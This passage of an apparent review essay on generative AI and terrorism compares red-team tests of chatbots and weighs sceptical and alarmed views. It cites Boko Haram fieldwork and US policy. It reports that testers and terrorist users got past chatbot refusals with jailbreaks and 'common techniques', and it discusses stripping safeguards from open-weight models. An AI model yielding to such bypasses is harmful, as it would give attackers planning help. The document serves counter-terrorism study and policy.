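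All four chatbots produced plans, each in under 12 hours. Each also refused requests, removed information or suspended an account at some point, but GAO's staff got around these safeguards with common techniques. GAO then used research, surveillance and expert interviews to check whether the plans were viable. None of the other tests attempted as thorough a check. GAO acknowledged that the information "wasn't new" and said the danger was that chatbots could assemble in hours what would otherwise take weeks or months. That is a claim of uplift, but the summary doesn't describe a comparison group that attempted the same planning without AI.

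Four successes out of four prove that determined investigators could do this, but they do not establish a success rate. GAO cautioned that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. GAO is not selling a service or collecting signatures for a petition, but its audience is Congress, where alarming findings are useful to anyone who wants new rules. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) ran the findings under a warning from Senator Maggie Hassan. None of these tests observed real attackers. Evidence about them has to come from fieldwork such as Juelich's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), in which former members of Boko Haram describe using AI.

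Another project deals with who judges the replies. Jankowicz's *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (2026) reports that the Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand, has tested 11 chatbots on whether they might push a user towards violence. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* explains that the team has both AI and human judges rate simulated conversations, and treats the expert human ratings as the standard. The foundation works with governments and technology companies, so it has partners on both sides of the argument about regulation.

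### Comparing the results

| Test | Sample | What the testers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weimann and colleagues, summer 2023 | 5 chatbots, 2,250 replies | Relevant answers, harmful or not | 50% of replies |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN, late 2025 | 10 chatbots, 18 scenarios | Chatbots that helped in more than half of replies | 8 of 10 chatbots |
| Tech Against Terrorism, July 2026 | 27 models, nearly 2,500 replies | Usable help beyond a web search | About a third of replies |
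| Tech Against Terrorism, October 2026 | More than 130 models | Models with one complete answer on a mass-casualty subject, or a score below 90 | Three in five models |
| GAO, spring 2026 | 4 chatbots, 2 scenarios | Chatbots that produced a feasible plan once investigators had bypassed safeguards | 4 of 4 chatbots |

Chatbots answer more requests when the stated purpose sounds harmless, and of the 2023 findings this one has held up best. Later tests also found large differences between products. Perplexity was the most permissive service in both 2023 and late 2025, though the two teams asked different questions. The July benchmark gives some support to Weimann and colleagues' guess about vocabulary. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or buying firearms. Developers seem to have trained their models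 most heavily to refuse requests about the most recognisable threats.

Later evidence gives less support to the article's doubts about jailbreaks. GAO's investigators met safeguards on every platform and needed bypassing techniques to get past them. Claude is the clearest case. It refused most reliably in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test and tied for first in Tech Against Terrorism's July ranking with Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, yet it still produced an attack plan for GAO. The rankings mostly reflect how a chatbot responds to a fairly simple request, but an attacker can make many requests in an afternoon.

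The two tests differ too much for their percentages to show whether models have improved. In 2023, 47% of the replies to Weimann's team were non-responsive, while the models in Tech Against Terrorism's July 2026 benchmark fully refused 57% of requests. But Weimann's team used jailbreaks in most of its runs and included a question about first aid, while Tech Against Terrorism used no jailbreaks and mostly tested models that companies had published for download. Either difference could produce a ten-point gap by itself.

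To show a trend, someone would have to put the same requests to successive versions of the same products and score the answers the same way. Lakomy did this on a small scale in 2023, when he repeated his most worrying requests a few months later. Tech Against Terrorism is now best placed to do it regularly, but its two 2026 rounds do not yet form a series, because between July and October it enlarged the sample about fivefold and changed its main published result from a share of replies to a share of models.

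## Whether generative AI has changed terrorism: critics, replies and field evidence

Tests can show what chatbots will supply, but not whether terrorists use it or whether it makes attacks more frequent or deadlier. The first reactions to "Generating Terror" often conflated these questions. Although the test had involved no real terrorists, Miri Eisin of the authors' own institute called the findings "exceedingly disturbing" in Ynetnews. She expected terrorists to produce far more fake news and fake platforms, which she said was already happening in the war with Hamas.

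By November 2024, Weimann had a follow-up chapter forthcoming, "Generative AI and Terrorism". The sharper discussion came from people who doubted that the threat was large.

### The case for a smaller threat

Two months after the article appeared, Wells (2024) tried to give a more measured assessment of the threat in *The Next Paradigm-Shattering Threat?*. He listed warnings that AI could groom young people, find vulnerable targets or make bioterrorism more likely. There was little evidence at the time for judging these warnings, because most public evidence of terrorists using generative AI concerned propaganda.

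Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, who work on protective security at Coventry University, had more evidence available when they made the sceptical case in the *CTC Sentinel* in May 2026. They asked what terrorists can do with generative AI that they could not do before. They start from the idea of an affordance, a use that somebody finds in a tool whether or not its designers intended it. In the 1970s, for example, the Provisional IRA built bombs using a cheap Swiss timer designed to remind motorists about their parking meters. The three researchers took nineteen features from two earlier lists of what makes a technology attractive to terrorists and grouped them under capability, availability and effect. They admit that nobody has tested either list empirically, so their framework is a way to sort arguments, not a measurement.

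Generative AI is widely available because chatbots are cheap, simple and open to anyone with an internet connection, though in Chad, which faces a severe terrorist threat, only 13% of people were online in 2025. Its effect on terrorists' capability is mixed. Chatbots speed up propaganda and research on targets, but most of that information was already available, and chatbots can mislead terrorists by inventing facts. New kinds of weapon remain speculative. Al-Qa`ida put significant resources into chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s without ever showing a serious capability, and Glazzard and colleagues expect such weapons to keep requiring a lot of skill.

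They are most doubtful that AI-generated propaganda has much effect. People judge what they read by their existing beliefs and the views of those around them. The propaganda must also compete for scarce attention with the machine-made content that everyone else can now produce in bulk. A movement that prizes religious authority may also lose standing with its followers if it uses AI to produce its messages.

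Some of these doubts rest on little research. Glazzard and colleagues cite a review of 28 studies on AI and terrorism, only one of which considered, briefly, how terrorists might benefit from easier access to information. With so little research on the question, the lack of findings is weak evidence that terrorists do not benefit.

Glazzard and colleagues' argument most weakens the inference that "Generating Terror" draws from terrorists' record of adopting online tools. They accept the record but distinguish between communication and attacks. Terrorists were early users of newspapers, television and social media because terrorism is a form of communication. For attacks, they have preferred whatever is cheap and at hand, such as knives and vehicles. Chatbots can serve both purposes, but the record gives good reason to expect terrorists to use them for propaganda and much less reason to expect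 them to use them for planning attacks. Weimann's own 2008 distinction between communicative and operational uses of the internet could have led his team to the same conclusion.

Clara Broekaert and Colin Clarke describe an attack that fits this pattern in an article for the Hudson Institute. The man who attacked New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 used ordinary consumer smart glasses for reconnaissance, but he killed people with a truck.

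Glazzard and colleagues make only brief use of Weimann's test. They find it intriguing that the chatbots answered almost as often without a jailbreak, which they describe as simply asking the model to complete the task. In half of the runs without a jailbreak, however, the researchers set the request inside a story or a hypothetical case. The sceptics also treat the successful answers as useful to terrorists, which is more than the study's definition of success allows. The jailbreak finding arguably supports the opposing view. If a user needs no special technique, chatbots are easier for an untrained person to misuse, and ease of use is one of the things the sceptics say terrorists look for.

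They think exaggerating the threat of AI-enabled terrorism is itself harmful, because it diverts money and attention from other counter-terrorism work and because self-reinforcing fear can push governments into bad decisions. Their main example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which its supporters justified partly by the danger of terrorists acquiring weapons of mass destruction. Another is President Obama's 2009 warning about cyberattacks by al-Qa`ida, but nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Weimann himself found cyberterrorism overrated in 2004 for much the same reasons.

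The main weakness of the sceptical case is that it sets too high a standard. Glazzard and colleagues ask whether generative AI fundamentally alters terrorism or significantly improves what terrorists can do, and they distinguish greater efficiency from transformation. But a tool that enabled a few bombings a year to succeed when they would otherwise have failed would matter a great deal, even if it didn't change the nature of terrorism.

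### Hadley's reply

Adam Hadley, who founded and runs Tech Against Terrorism, answered them in the same journal in July 2026. He agreed with nearly all of their reasoning but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that if terrorists like technology that is cheap, simple, adaptable and hard to detect, an open-weight model with its safeguards removed is close to ideal. Someone who runs it on private hardware has no account for a company to suspend, leaves no log with a provider and cannot lose access to it.

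Hadley's argument is stronger on availability than on capability, as some of its own evidence suggests. Stripping out a model's refusals can damage its performance, and the most capable open-weight models are too large for a home computer. Hadley answers that somebody could host a stripped model in a permissive country and let anyone with an account use it. That is plausible, but the user would again depend on a provider, which might keep logs, so for now a terrorist would have to give up some privacy to use the strongest models.

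Hadley puts most weight on people who radicalise themselves online. He thinks a chatbot might settle a doubt, correct a mistake or just take the plan seriously, and that these small influences would add up over a long conversation. He doesn't expect a single answer to turn a harmless person into a bomb-maker. The sceptics mention a similar case, that of Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested at Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT was released. He had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. The chatbot was a confidant rather than an instructor, and the case doesn't show whether he would have gone to Windsor without it.

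Both sides worry that limited money will go to the wrong threat. The sceptics fear that concern about AI-enabled terrorism will draw money away from ordinary counter-terrorism, while Hadley complains that concern about remote scenarios, in which AI escapes human control, draws it away from work against terrorism, fraud and child abuse. Each side thinks the danger the other emphasises is hypothetical, so the dispute depends largely on what terrorists have actually done with AI.

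### Inside Boko Haram

The most direct evidence on an organised group comes from Antonia Juelich's fieldwork in northeast Nigeria, which the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published in July 2026. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes the 57 face-to-face interviews she held with 27 former members of Boko Haram in summer 2025 and early 2026. Boko Haram is split into two rival factions, one aligned with the Islamic State.

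The interviewees said the factions had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek for help with weapons, explosives, tactics and security, and to review operations. Foreign jihadists came to the camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders, and some 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. Both factions set up specialist units that put questions to the chatbots, passed the answers up to commanders and managed the subscriptions. Ordinary fighters generally had no access.

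According to Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*, the factions have used AI since 2023. If so, they started before "Generating Terror" forecast it. The article also led readers to expect a different pattern of spread, since it stressed how easily people with little technical knowledge can use ChatGPT. These factions relied on outside trainers and let only a few people use the tools. Low internet use in the region did little to hinder them, because a group that sends all its questions through one unit needs only a few connections.

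Juelich's interviewees contradict the sceptics on this point, at least for their own factions. In May, Glazzard and colleagues had cited an unpublished paper by Thomas Hegghammer, a scholar of jihadism, who observed that jihadists did not appear to be using generative AI and thought they had no operational need for it. Religious scruples did not hold the interviewees back either. "God has helped us, and so will AI," one former commander said. They evidently did not let distrust of algorithms stop them from using AI for weapons, though such distrust may matter for sermons.

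This is strong evidence that the factions have used generative AI, because their former members give much the same account even though the factions are rivals and received their training through different contacts.

The evidence of uplift is weaker. Former members described more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units, but they were sometimes recalling events from a year or more earlier, and the study does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities. One former fighter said the group had once sent 200 men and lost 60, then learned with the help of AI that 20 could be enough, but it might have learned this from the losses alone. The foreign trainers may also explain the changes, since the networks that provided the AI training have long spread weapons skills and battlefield tactics too.

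The study does not claim that AI enabled any attack that would have been impossible without it. It refutes the idea that operational use is hypothetical, but not the sceptics' distinction between efficiency and transformation. It also offers little direct support for Hadley's prediction, because the interviewees named mainstream products, not stripped models. The group may not have needed stripped models, since its trained users could often get past the safeguards on ordinary ones.

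Readers have already overstated the finding about safeguards. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, which is separate from Weimann's institute, took the study to show how easily terrorist groups can get past all the chatbots' guardrails. In a passage that ADF Magazine quotes, Juelich wrote only that users had circumvented "some safeguards". Her interviewees also described refusals, and the study did not examine whether the same methods would defeat the latest safeguards.

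### Plots elsewhere

The Hague centre, ICCT, made that remark in its October 2026 analysis, *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI*, which examines twelve violent plots that chatbots supported. The analysis leaves propaganda aside to look at operational use in Europe and North America, where the centre has identified at least eleven plots involving generative AI since the beginning of 2025. It opens with a teenager whom Canadian police arrested in Montreal in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack. The police allege that the teenager used AI in the potential planning, which leaves open whether the answers were any good.

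A collection like this can show what plotters ask chatbots for, but not how common the practice is, because it includes only plots linked to AI. To find out whether chatbots change outcomes, researchers would have to compare these plots with similar ones that didn't involve AI and see which got further.

Tech Against Terrorism keeps a longer list of more than 30 public cases, which involve at least 11 tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. According to its press release, the cases involve terrorism, violent extremism or "mass violence", so some of the attackers may have had no political aim. A link to a death also doesn't mean the chatbot contributed to it.

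In November 2025 an explosion killed people at the Red Fort in New Delhi. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that a cell aligned with al-Qa`ida had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand. This is evidence that the cell used ChatGPT. To establish whether ChatGPT contributed to the attack, an investigator would also need to know what it answered, what the attackers already knew and which instructions they followed.

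Hadley regards arrests and prosecutions as a lagging indicator, because they reflect what people did months or years earlier and include only cases that led to charges. He is probably right that the list is too short. But it may also grow because investigators have learned to look for chatbot conversations, even if plotters' habits stay the same.

European security services do not yet describe a changed threat. Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues (*In Their Eyes*, 2026) studied 41 official reports from services in 23 EU countries and found the overall threat "persistent rather than fundamentally transformed". Two of the four researchers, Uljana Vlagyimirova and Thomas Renard, also worked on the analysis of the twelve plots, which describes AI as quickly becoming a key feature of terrorist activities. The two findings are compatible, because plotters may turn to chatbots as readily as other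 people do without carrying out more attacks or different ones. However, the official reports cover terrorism in general and most came out in 2025, so they would not reflect a recent change.

### What became of the policies

"Generating Terror" welcomed the EU's AI Act, which remains in force, and President Biden's executive order, which is no longer in force. The article also asked governments to monitor misuse. In the United States, the closest thing to a legal requirement to do so is a stalled bill.

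August Pfluger, a Republican congressman from Texas, introduced the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act in February 2025, and the House of Representatives passed it that November. According to the summary on Congress.wiki, an unofficial site, the bill would require the Department of Homeland Security, each year for five years, to publish an assessment of how foreign terrorist organisations and individuals use generative AI. The bill was still in a Senate committee when MeriTalk reported on it in 2026.

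According to the summary, each assessment must review incidents in which AI was used to spread violent extremist messages, and any attempts to use it to enhance chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Most of what former Boko Haram members described, such as help with conventional explosives, captured weapons and tactics, fits neither category. An annual count limited to these categories could miss the best-documented operational use so far.

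In March 2026 Pfluger also asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to examine terrorists' use of AI and the federal response to it. In his letter, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published, he warned that generative AI and AI agents "could fundamentally alter the global terrorism landscape". He also acknowledged, in a passage that Capitol Releases reproduces, that the challenges of countering such threats "are not well understood". GAO accepted the request but told MeriTalk that it was waiting for staff to become available. The covert tests that GAO ran that spring were narrower, examining only what four chatbots will give a determined user.

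Hadley criticised the checks that governments make on new models before release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed US agencies to adopt a voluntary framework for such checks by August, along with classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. The US government's agreements with the major AI companies cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Hadley saw no plan to test systematically how models respond to requests for help with an act of terrorism.

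The gap he describes looks real. The existing checks should catch some of the worst dangers, since a chemical weapon is dangerous whoever makes it, but they are less likely to catch requests about ordinary bombs, guns and small-unit tactics. Hadley also wants any developer of a powerful open-weight model to try removing the model's safeguards before release and to publish the results. He knew of no developer that had done this for a major open-weight release.
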